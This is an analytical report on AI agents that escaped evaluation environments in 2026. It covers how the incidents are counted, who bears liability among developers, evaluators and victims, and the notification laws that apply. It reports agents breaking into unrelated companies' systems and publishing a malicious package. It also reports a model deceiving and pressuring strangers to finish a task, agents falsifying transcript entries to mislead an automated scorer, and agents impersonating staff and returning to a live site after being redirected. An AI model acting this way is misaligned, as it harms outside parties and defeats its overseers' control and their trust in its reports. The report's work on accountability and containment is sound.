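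Outsiders can rarely check a claim that an incident did no damage. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually omit sensitive records such as an agent's reasoning. The paper is about finding the causes of incidents, but the missing records also make it hard to verify claims about damage.

### One incident or several

In August, Irregular argued that the disclosures after Anthropic's in July all concerned the same underlying issue, which it traced to a single evaluation scenario, and were "not materially separate incidents". Woodward disagreed, arguing that a shared root cause does not make several events a single incident.

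Irregular's position is reasonable for prevention, because several developers used the same faulty environment and one repair could protect outsiders from all their models. If each developer's announcement counted as a new failure, readers might think that Irregular had kept making the same mistake after learning of it. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, assessing a campaign under the US severity scheme also involves deciding whether incidents are connected and how to combine them.

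Each affected party had its own systems to check and credentials to replace. A manufacturer that fits the same faulty brake to many cars has one defect to correct, but each crash is still a separate accident. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows such cases to be grouped, but grouping them does not mean that only one organisation was harmed.

Irregular's description also fits some of Anthropic's cases poorly. Its post focuses on the company that shared a fictional target's name. The malicious package and the scan of about 9,000 targets also depended on the open connection, but they involved different targets, methods and affected parties. Irregular has an obvious interest in a low count, and its post gives no total.

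Woodward also accused Irregular of contradicting itself by writing elsewhere in the post that internet access is related to "many different recent incidents by multiple organizations". That criticism is less convincing, because the passage could refer to the cases at UK AISI and OpenAI, which did not involve Irregular's environment.

News reports often count by developer. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) gives one breach each to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, although Anthropic alone had reported break-ins at three organisations. The totals change much more when other units are used:

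| Unit | Anthropic's July disclosure | UK AISI's July test | Attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause | One open connection | Unclear rules on internet use | Several, including a software flaw and tasks that may have been impossible |
| Test scenario | Up to three | Up to two cyber ranges | Mainly ExploitGym |
| Run or agent | 6 runs | 10 runs | About 700 agents |
| Action | No total given | 19 unsanctioned actions | About 17,600 reconstructed actions |
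| Organisation entered | 3 | None known, apart from one person's isolated container | Hugging Face, plus customer accounts at two other companies |
| Machine | 15 that ran the package, plus those in the other two cases | Probably one container | 41 production machines, plus others |

The word "action" can refer to different things in different reports. UK AISI's count of 19 actions includes only unsanctioned ones, while Hugging Face's figure covers individual steps in a long intrusion. The ratio between the two counts therefore doesn't measure how much worse the Hugging Face incident was.

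The right unit for counting incidents depends on the question. An engineer looking for faults to repair should count root causes, and someone studying how often a model misbehaves should count runs. Counting affected organisations is better for measuring the burden on outsiders. Most of the confusion would disappear if every disclosure gave all three numbers.

### Why the published rates can't be compared

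Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model entered a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500 (0.004%). UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The second rate is roughly 1,900 times the first, but these rates don't measure how dangerous each test was.

Most of the gap could come from what each organisation counted. Anthropic's six runs all involved a break-in, but UK AISI also counted actions such as registering an account. By Anthropic's standard, UK AISI would have had no cases, or one if an agent gained control of the isolated container. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) warns against confusing out-of-scope behaviour with a sandbox escape.

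If 122 runs produced no break-ins, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, which is hundreds of times Anthropic's rate. That limit comes from a common statistical rule. If an event never occurs in n independent runs, its rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The sample is too small to show which test was more likely to lead to a break-in.

The organisations also selected their runs differently. Anthropic searched a large archive for runs in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it had any reason to. UK AISI's agents all worked on long, difficult tasks, which give an agent more chances to get stuck and look for another way to complete the task.

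Internet access also differed. UK AISI deliberately gave its agents an open connection, while Anthropic told its models they had none. A model told this may never try to go online, which would lower the rate. But if it does get online, having been told otherwise may make it more likely to attack whatever it finds.

The averages also depend on which models are run and how often. Nine of UK AISI's ten runs with unsanctioned actions used Mythos 5, so the overall rate would probably have been lower if the institute had run that model less often, even if no model had behaved differently. The runs were also not independent, because some agents built on what earlier agents had left behind.

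Irregular's estimate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations looks closer to Anthropic's. But Irregular did not explain which simulations count as advanced or how many it had run, and the two figures may include some of the same runs. A more useful rate would divide the number of attacks on the company with the matching name by the number of runs of that scenario. Irregular's post says only that models stayed inside the simulation in the "vast majority" of those runs.

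### How many incidents there have been

Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to the TechRadar column. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The columnist's own count, which draws on the companies' reports and other documented cases, is "most likely over 80".

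The column does not list the cases or explain what counts as one, so readers can't check either number. Its author co-founded Mitiga, which stands to benefit if companies worry more about such attacks. The higher count could still be right, since companies may well disclose only some of their incidents, but the author's interest is a reason to want the list of cases.

Both figures also cover more than hacking tests. One of the column's examples is a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. According to the Associated Press, the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip affected an outsider, but nobody had asked the model to hack anything.

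Much larger counts cover different kinds of events. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary, says these were cases of agents acting outside the bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. They ranged from sandbox escapes to agents prompting themselves, so many may never have affected an outsider.

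OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to Tom's Guide. A TechRadar article gives a lower count of incidents at four companies, but both figures can be correct because one incident can affect many organisations. OpenAI's total also includes organisations that were only possibly affected, so it is not a count of confirmed breaches.

No independent count with a published method appears to exist. The OECD's monitor is independent of the developers, but its entries overlap. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, created a blog tag for accidental cyberattacks, which helps find cases but was not designed to count them all. The Associated Press timeline covers only notable events and orders them by the date they became public. It lists Mythos 5's pressure on the open-source maintainer under 23 October, when Anthropic disclosed its review, although UK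 AISI had reported the same conduct in August. A count of disclosures would therefore include it at least twice.

An independent count would also need a rule for uncertain cases. In September the research group Transluce reported apparently failed attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, and the government saw no sign of a compromise. The attempts could appear in a list of suspected incidents, but not yet in a count of confirmed breaches or of incidents caused by a particular developer.

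## Who is responsible: developer, evaluator or customer

Most of the 2026 incidents involved several organisations, and the contracts that divided the work between them are not public. The best available guide to responsibility is therefore who controlled each safeguard, because that organisation could have used it better, whatever its contract required.

### Who controlled each safeguard

Most of the detail about Irregular's tests comes from Anthropic, because the other developers have said less about their arrangements with the firm.

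| Safeguard | Tests at Irregular | UK AISI's test | OpenAI's internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of target name | Irregular | Not public; no mix-up of names reported | OpenAI used ExploitGym's tasks; no mix-up of names reported |
| Network isolation | Irregular; what it had agreed with each developer is not public | UK AISI, which opened the connection on purpose | OpenAI |
| Prompt and scope | Anthropic wrote the prompt for its runs and Irregular supplied the scenario; not public for the other developers | UK AISI | OpenAI |
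| Model safeguards | Anthropic for its own models; not public for the others | UK AISI switched off the classifiers, as the developers allowed it to | OpenAI |
| Live monitoring | Who was supposed to watch is not public | UK AISI; whether the developers could also watch is not public | OpenAI |
| Log review | Anthropic and Irregular; not public for the other developers | UK AISI | OpenAI |
| Power to stop | Anthropic and Irregular; not public for the other developers | UK AISI; whether the developers could have cut off their models is not public | OpenAI |

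OpenAI had no outside evaluator to share responsibility with. The supplier of the software that its agents exploited might bear a little of the responsibility, but OpenAI hosted that software itself. OpenAI also could have stopped the evaluation after the June alert, but on-call staff let it continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

UK AISI controlled nearly everything in its test except the models' training. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute's technical report lists five possible contributing factors. These include the disabled safeguards and the lack of explicit limits on internet use, both of which the institute chose.

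The developers supplied the models, and one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, was willing to deceive strangers to finish a hard task. UK AISI had relied on the models' alignment training when it left rules about the internet out of its instructions, so it could argue that the training failed. That argument is weak coming from an evaluator, whose job is to find out how a model behaves before anyone relies on it. UK AISI now accepts that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

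Anthropic and Irregular had overlapping control over the tests at Irregular. Anthropic lists precautions on both companies' sides that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely: checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live, and reading transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. The overlap was dangerous because Anthropic wrote the prompt, but the prompt described Irregular's machines, and apparently nobody checked the description against the machines themselves.

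### How the parties describe their own fault

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, without explaining what each company had understood. It says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a blameless post-mortem (a review that looks for causes rather than culprits). This commitment covers repairs, and the words "as if" leave legal fault open. US federal courts generally don't let a claimant prove negligence by pointing to the defendant's later repairs. The commitment is still useful because it includes stricter checks on vendors, which only a customer can carry out.

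Irregular blames "human oversight" for the fictional company's name, meaning that somebody missed the match. The firm's clearest acceptance of fault so far came in November, in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure, and conceded that the isolation controls were not set up as intended.

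Irregular usually has two or three days to test a model before its release, but neither the firm nor its customers have explained who sets that deadline. If the developers' release schedules left no time for checks, the developers share the blame for the problems those checks would have found. An evaluator that accepts an unsafe deadline is also at fault.

In its August notice, OpenAI referred to a "misconfiguration" in Irregular's test environment without saying who made the mistake. It also promised to review its own part in outside tests. The review would cover how OpenAI identifies high-risk evaluations, agrees on their scope and assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. OpenAI also wanted clearer expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring, stop conditions and notification. These are reasonable duties for a customer, although OpenAI did not admit to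 neglecting them.

Critics have mostly focused on Irregular. In The Record, Woodward identifies three explanations in the firm's post for the name match: somebody made a mistake, the real domain was little known, and new domains can appear after a test has been designed. He argues that only one can be the actual cause, and that Irregular's plan to keep rechecking names would directly address only the last. The first two seem compatible, since a careless search is more likely to miss an obscure website. But Woodward is right that it matters which explanation is true, because if the domain already existed, a simple lookup of registered names could have found it, however few people had heard of it.

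Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec criticised Irregular's complaint that existing tools are bad at monitoring hacking tests. He thinks Irregular should have solved this problem before it sold such tests.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents would tell us about what models can do if four developers had independently lost control of them, but that a single misconfigured environment makes this a matter of supplier management. On that reading, the developers still bear some responsibility, because managing a supplier is the customer's job. Four of the world's best-resourced AI companies used the same firm, and apparently none of them confirmed that its environment was isolated.

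Anthropic was responsible as the customer because it failed to check the environment. It was also responsible as the developer because it trained Opus 4.7, which continued after it recognised a real company, and poor supplier management does not explain that bad behaviour.

### Negligence and foreseeability

No known court decision has divided the losses from evaluation spillover. An affected company would probably sue for negligence, and would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused it damage by doing so. The details vary among US states and between the United States and England.

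American courts sometimes test for a breach of duty with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under the formula, a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. Suppose an evaluator runs 5,000 simulations, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of an intrusion that would cost an outsider $200,000. The expected loss is 5,000 × 1/20,000 × $200,000, or $50,000. If a $2,000 check of the network would prevent nearly all of that loss, omitting the check is negligent under the formula.

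A court would use the risk that the evaluator should have recognised before the tests, which may differ from the rate the evaluator calculated later. But the precautions in these cases would probably have taken little work. Lahav told Bloomberg that the fix was "actually very straightforward" and took less than a day. His statement may have reassured customers, but it would also help a claimant argue that Irregular should have done the same work before the tests.

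OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Because OpenAI already uses these guardrails elsewhere, it cannot easily argue that using them in the test was impractical. It could say that some of them would have interfered with the test, but that argument does not apply to a monitor that only alerts staff.

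OpenAI could also argue that its mistakes are obvious only in retrospect. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's concession about the early warning signs, which includes the words "with the benefit of hindsight". The qualification matters because courts judge a defendant by what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time. A claimant could answer by pointing to what OpenAI's staff had already seen by early July.

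The harm must also have been foreseeable, but usually only in its general kind, so nobody needs to have predicted that a model would publish a malicious package and get into a security company that way. Irregular and OpenAI intended their tests to be cut off from the internet, and an obvious reason to isolate a hacking agent is to protect real systems from it. Experts also told CyberScoop that models are known to keep working on a command until they find a way around obstacles. UK AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour this extensive and severe, but that would help it only if milder interference with outsiders had also been unforeseeable.

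The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle for claimants. Courts in England and many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury to a person or damage to property. A company that pays investigators and replaces stolen credentials may have suffered only this kind of loss. It could argue that altered data is damaged property, but copying leaves the original intact. English courts make an exception when the defendant assumed responsibility to the claimant, which is hard to show if the tester did not know the claimant existed.

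The CFAA also allows some victims to sue, and its definition of loss includes the cost of responding to an intrusion. But most claims over an intrusion require the same intentional access as a criminal charge, and the statute rules out civil claims for negligent software design. An affected company with a good argument about fault could therefore still recover little.

### Contractors and hazardous activities

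A customer is generally not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor. A developer may therefore avoid some liability by sending its tests to an outside firm, but it remains liable for its own negligence, for example in choosing the firm, giving it instructions or supervising the parts of the work that the developer controls. Anthropic wrote the prompt and could review the transcripts, so a claimant could sue it over its own conduct without arguing that it is liable for Irregular's.

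A developer could face a similar claim over UK AISI's test if it knew a model had a dangerous tendency and did not warn the institute. Anthropic said in September that it already knew of recklessness in other settings. There is no public record of when it learned this or what it told UK AISI before the July test.

US courts can also impose strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, including the likelihood and severity of harm, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, and whether its value to the community outweighs its danger.

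The case for applying strict liability to hacking tests is that few organisations run them, and they put outsiders at risk who don't know about the tests or benefit directly from them. An affected company cannot prepare for a test it has not heard of, whereas a developer can raise the price of its models to cover the cost of accidents. Strict liability would also spare the company from having to prove who misconfigured what, when the defendants hold nearly all the evidence.

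Reasonable care would apparently have prevented the incidents at Irregular, which weakens the argument for strict liability there. If the fix was as simple as Lahav claims, his firm looks more negligent, but its tests look less like an activity that is dangerous even when done carefully. The argument for strict liability is stronger in OpenAI's case because its agents exploited a flaw that nobody had reported, although a physical air gap would probably still have protected outsiders.

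The type of harm is also a problem for strict liability. The newer *Restatement (Third)* applies it to activities with a highly significant risk of physical harm, which does not obviously include stolen data. In England, the comparable rule from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) protects interests in land and would not help a company whose database a model had copied. Legislators could create strict liability for tests that reach outsiders' systems, but under present law negligence is the more promising claim.

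### Two defendants and a weak password

Suppose a developer hires an evaluator to test a model. The evaluator leaves the internet connected, the developer tells the model that it is disconnected, and the model enters an unrelated company's system by guessing a weak password. The company spends $500,000 on the response. A court allows it to recover this loss and assigns 50% of the fault to the evaluator, 30% to the developer and 20% to the company. These figures are invented.

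The company bears some responsibility because a better password would have kept the model out. Its share is the smallest because it played no part in connecting a hacking agent to the internet. Irregular has pointed out that the real website in its shared-name case lacked common protections, but in England and most US states this would normally reduce a negligence claim rather than defeat it. A few states, including Maryland and Virginia, bar the claim entirely if the claimant's own negligence contributed to the harm.

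After the reduction, the company can recover $400,000. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the full amount from either defendant, and the one that pays can claim contribution from the other. If the developer pays the $400,000, it can recover $250,000 from the evaluator. Under several liability, each defendant owes the company only its own share.

| Situation | Company bears | Developer bears | Evaluator bears |
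|---|---|---|---|
| Both defendants can pay | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Evaluator can pay only $100,000; joint and several liability | $100,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Evaluator can pay only $100,000; several liability | $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Both can pay, and the evaluator has promised the developer a full indemnity | $100,000 | Nothing | $400,000 |

An indemnity clause is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. It changes who finally pays, but the affected company, which did not sign it, can still sue either defendant. Courts often require clear wording before an indemnity covers the other party's own negligence. The evaluator can also only keep the promise as far as its money and insurance allow. Bloomberg reports that Irregular raised $80 million in one funding round. That would easily cover the loss in this example, but a single faulty environment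 can lead to many claims at once.

English law generally applies joint and several liability and lets courts divide the loss between defendants according to what is just and equitable. US states differ. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, keeps joint and several liability for financial losses but not for harms such as emotional distress.

### What a test contract should settle

A test contract can require someone to check whether the model could reach a third party's system. Before the incidents became public, participants at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 identified a need for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and incident notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that they also stressed clear responsibilities across vendors and access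 to useful evidence.

Irregular's own terms are not public. The firm promised a white paper on safe testing but had given no publication date by mid-August, and the paper does not appear to have been published. In the meantime, it plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. This could prevent another misunderstanding if someone also checks that the machines match the document, since both companies could agree that a network is closed and be wrong.

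The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary, but a contract can make them binding. They include giving clear instructions on scope, testing controls before relying on them, and building ways to stop an agent quickly. According to The Vanguard USA, operators should also have shutdown policies for when monitoring fails or someone tampers with it. The National Law Review adds that leadership should be satisfied with a risk assessment before a test starts.

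When a developer and a contractor run a test together, each can assume that the other has done these things. A contract for a test like Irregular's should therefore assign at least the following:

- **Isolation:** The evaluator tests every route out of the environment shortly before the run, and the developer sees the results or repeats the check.
- **Targets:** The evaluator compares fictional names with registered domains before each run, because somebody may have registered a matching one since the last check.
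- **Instructions:** Both parties approve the final prompt, including any claims about the network.
- **Monitoring:** A named person watches the run, with a substitute for absences.
- **Stopping:** Either party can stop the test without the other's consent.

A later case illustrates the need for a substitute. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October test by the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs, whose agents had an impossible task and instructions never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist, tried to attack the site and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory moved them to a local copy, but they returned to the real site twice. The firm's own report mentions a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch has since proposed that evaluators obtain informed consent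 before a test, monitor it actively and report on it fully afterwards.

Contracts also need to cover faults found after a test. The SC Media column proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the harness version, the network policy actually in force, the targets and the model's safeguards. If the evaluator found a serious fault in an environment used for a customer's test, it would have to tell that customer, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. The customer could also demand a list of its past runs that used the faulty configuration.

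These terms suit Irregular's case because one customer's review apparently exposed a fault that also affected others. Irregular notified OpenAI within two days, so it could evidently trace some affected tests without such a clause. Smaller customers might not get the same attention unless their contracts require it. The proposal protects customers, but an affected party would benefit only indirectly, when the records help someone find the intrusion.

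Developers and evaluators could promise to pay affected parties' reasonable investigation costs without requiring proof of fault. English law allows a contract to give third parties an enforceable right of this kind, and US law has similar rules for intended beneficiaries. The developer and evaluator could then divide the cost through an indemnity backed by insurance. Such a promise would avoid the restrictions on claims for financial loss and give both of them a reason to spend money on prevention.

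### Investigations and lawsuits

Federal inquiries have not yet produced public findings on responsibility. On 30 September, Reuters reported that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official had confirmed an industry-wide probe covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the probe began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could act against a developer that misled people about its safeguards, but it would not decide how a developer and an evaluator should share an affected company's loss.

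In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A Senate inquiry can make documents and testimony public, including evidence of who knew about the early warnings, but it cannot award damages.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the most direct test so far of a developer's responsibility. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face test itself, so that part of the case could clarify what precautions a developer must take to protect outsiders, but it would not settle how a developer and a contractor should divide responsibility.

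The incidents at Irregular would raise that issue, but no affected company is publicly known to have sued. In August, Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any of the affected organisations were considering legal action, and none answered. The affected companies may have settled privately or decided that a case would cost more than the intrusion did.

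## Who must be notified, and how quickly

A company that doesn't know about an intrusion cannot replace stolen credentials or sue. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, so they depended on Anthropic to tell them, which none of the seven laws compared below required it to do. Four of the laws require the organisation that suffered the breach to report it. The three that bind AI developers, one each in California, New York and the European Union, concern reports to public authorities. The two American ones apply only to far more serious harm than the 2026 tests are known to have caused.

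### What each recipient needs to know

The affected party has the most urgent work. Its staff need to know which system the model entered and when, which credentials it used, what it copied or changed, and which internet addresses the traffic came from, so that they can find the intrusion in their logs. They can do most of this work without knowing why the model attacked them. An early, incomplete notice is more useful than a full one a month later, because someone else may exploit the same weakness in the meantime.

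Regulators of data and cyber incidents protect people beyond the breached company. A data protection authority can check whether the company should warn its customers that someone has their details. A national cyber agency can compare reports and notice that the same attacker or flaw caused several incidents. When 15 systems ran Mythos 5's malicious package, for example, each owner could have seen only its own part of the event.

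An authority for frontier AI (the most capable models) needs to know what the model's instructions were, how it departed from them, which safeguards were off, and whether anyone is still running it in a similar environment. The breached company can't supply this information because the developer and the evaluator hold the transcripts. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate emergency containment if necessary. Before releasing a model, the developer would have to explain why it does not threaten national security, and any event that weakened a claim in that explanation would count as an incident. A break-in during a test could therefore qualify even if it did little damage.

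Reporting to an authority is also different from sharing lessons. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, and information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A developer can take part in such exchanges without telling an affected company what happened to it.

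### The reporting laws compared

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developer of a frontier model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Developer of a frontier model, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours |
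| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay; the Code of Practice gives 2 to 15 days |
| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | The organisation that controls the data, to the data protection authority; also to the people concerned if the risk to them is high | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
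| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, Article 23 | Organisations in listed sectors, to a national response team or authority | Significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| CIRCIA, the US critical-infrastructure reporting law | Covered critical-infrastructure organisations, to CISA | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours after reasonably believing that one occurred, once CISA's final rule is in effect |
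| SEC rule, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Company listed in the United States, in a public filing | Material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including models that the developer never releases. It defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
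- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The statute lists an autonomous cyberattack as one way this could happen, but the attack counts only if it could cause damage on that scale.

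Of the four items, only the one on deception has an exception for tests, and it covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". A hacking test is designed to make a model attack a target, not deceive its developer, so an agent that falsified its records during one would not be exempt merely because it was being tested.

The Hugging Face attack shows how high the reporting thresholds are. About 700 agents left a test and took over parts of another company's production systems, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury, so California's loss-of-control category did not apply. The deception category is arguable, since some agents falsified entries in their transcripts. But they did so mostly to mislead an automated scorer, and a regulator would have to show that this both subverted OpenAI's controls and demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. Outsiders may never learn whether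 a developer considered such a case reportable, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

New York's deadline is shorter than California's, but the two states now require developers to report about the same incidents. The broader bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording could have applied to a test like OpenAI's. Later amendments replaced it with a definition close to California's.

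### The European duty and its research exemption

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, must report these incidents.

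The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to demonstrate compliance, sets deadlines for a first report. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta declined.

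The five-day category fits spillover better than anything in the American laws because it expressly includes cyberattacks. However, Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but a test probably does not fall under that phrase just because the model attacks a real company. In the Act, the phrase refers to trials that somebody deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular meant to run one.

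The European Commission's guidelines apply a developer's obligations for a general-purpose model throughout the model's life cycle, starting with its main training run, so a developer could have to report an incident that happened before release. If the exemption for pre-release work prevails instead, it is strongest for models that the developer never intends to sell, such as the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. No court has decided between these readings.

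### Duties of the breached organisation

Under the GDPR, an organisation's 72-hour notification period begins when it becomes aware of the breach. The European Data Protection Board interprets this as being reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The organisation can investigate briefly before the period begins. NIS2 applies to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. Under the directive, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others.

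CIRCIA comes closest to mentioning security tests. It excludes incidents caused in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner, so ordinary penetration tests don't have to be reported. Spillover doesn't qualify because the owner of the affected system didn't request the test. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, so its rule, Item 1.05, depends on whether a reasonable investor would probably consider the incident important. The incident must also endanger the listed company's own systems or data. A listed developer would therefore not have to file under Item 1.05 just because its model broke into someone else's website.

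### The shared-name company under these laws

Some duties of the company that shared a fictional target's name depend on its location, its industry and the contents of the database rows that the model reached. None of these facts is public.

| Law | Anthropic (developer) | Irregular (evaluator) | The breached company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Bound by the law, but the case misses every threshold | Not bound | Not bound |
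| RAISE Act | Not yet in force; the case would miss its thresholds too | Not bound | Not bound |
| EU AI Act | Possibly had to report a serious cybersecurity breach, unless the research exemption applied | Not bound | Not bound |
| GDPR | No duty to report a breach of another company's data | Same | Must report if the data was personal and the breach was likely to put people at risk |
| NIS2 | No duty to report an incident in another company's systems | Same | Must report if it is in a listed sector and the incident was significant |
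| CIRCIA | Same | Same | Must report if the law covers it, the incident was substantial and the rule is in effect |
| SEC rule | No duty, because its own systems were not in danger | Same | Must file if it is listed in the United States and the incident was material |

The case falls well short of California's thresholds. Nobody was hurt, no loss close to $1 billion is known, and Opus 4.7 did not deceive its developer. Only the European duty might have bound Anthropic. If the theft of credentials and access to a production database counted as a serious breach, and the exemption did not apply, the code gave Anthropic five days to report, from 24 July, when it identified the case, to 29 July. Anthropic's account mentions notices to Irregular, the affected organisations and the Python registry, but no report to an authority.

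The GDPR may also have required Anthropic to justify keeping any personal data that its model copied into the transcripts. But it was the other company's security that was breached, so that company would still have had to report the breach.

The breached company might have had to meet several deadlines at once. Suppose it is listed in New York and covered by NIS2 and the GDPR. Anthropic's notice arrives on Monday 27 July, and at noon on Tuesday the company's staff confirm that an intruder reached customers' data. The NIS2 early warning is due by noon on Wednesday, and the fuller NIS2 notification and the GDPR report are due by noon on Friday. If management decides on Thursday that the incident is material, the SEC filing is due on Wednesday 5 August.

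None of these notification periods starts while only the developer knows about the breach. If Anthropic had waited another month, every deadline in this example would have fallen a month later, and nobody would have missed one. A strict 72-hour rule for the breached company therefore does very little to ensure prompt notification when someone else discovers the breach first.

Negligence law might fill part of this gap. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recognises that someone who creates a continuing danger, even innocently, has a duty to limit the harm, and a warning is an obvious way to do so. However, that duty concerns physical harm, so it is a poor fit for stolen credentials.

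OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Australia's parliament in October that they could choose whether to notify authorities of breaches by their agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. The newspaper adds that members of the US Congress have introduced legislation on reporting dangerous AI behaviour, but that no existing system generally requires such reports. OpenAI has also complained that the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting misalignment in training, evaluation and deployment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. In Britain, a House of Commons committee identified ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards, including the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near-misses, as Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee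 calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports.

### What the US agencies recommend

The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA go further than the statutes by recommending that operators coordinate with affected parties. According to the National Law Review, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target. In the Hugging Face case, that would include the storage service and the cloud customer whose accounts the agents used along the way. Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' responders, and pass on lessons to model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers.

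The agencies also advise operators to create a channel through which outsiders can report control incidents to them. Hugging Face had cut off its attackers a week before OpenAI realised whose agents they were, so a company under attack may well have the first useful evidence.

For reporting to government, the agencies recommend that an operator first meet its legal obligations, including any reports to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily send information about control incidents and near-misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The National Law Review notes that these voluntary reports should focus on what the agents did without authorisation and why, not only on which systems they compromised. Such reports would give an AI authority the information it needs and would cover near-misses, which none of the seven laws requires anyone to report.

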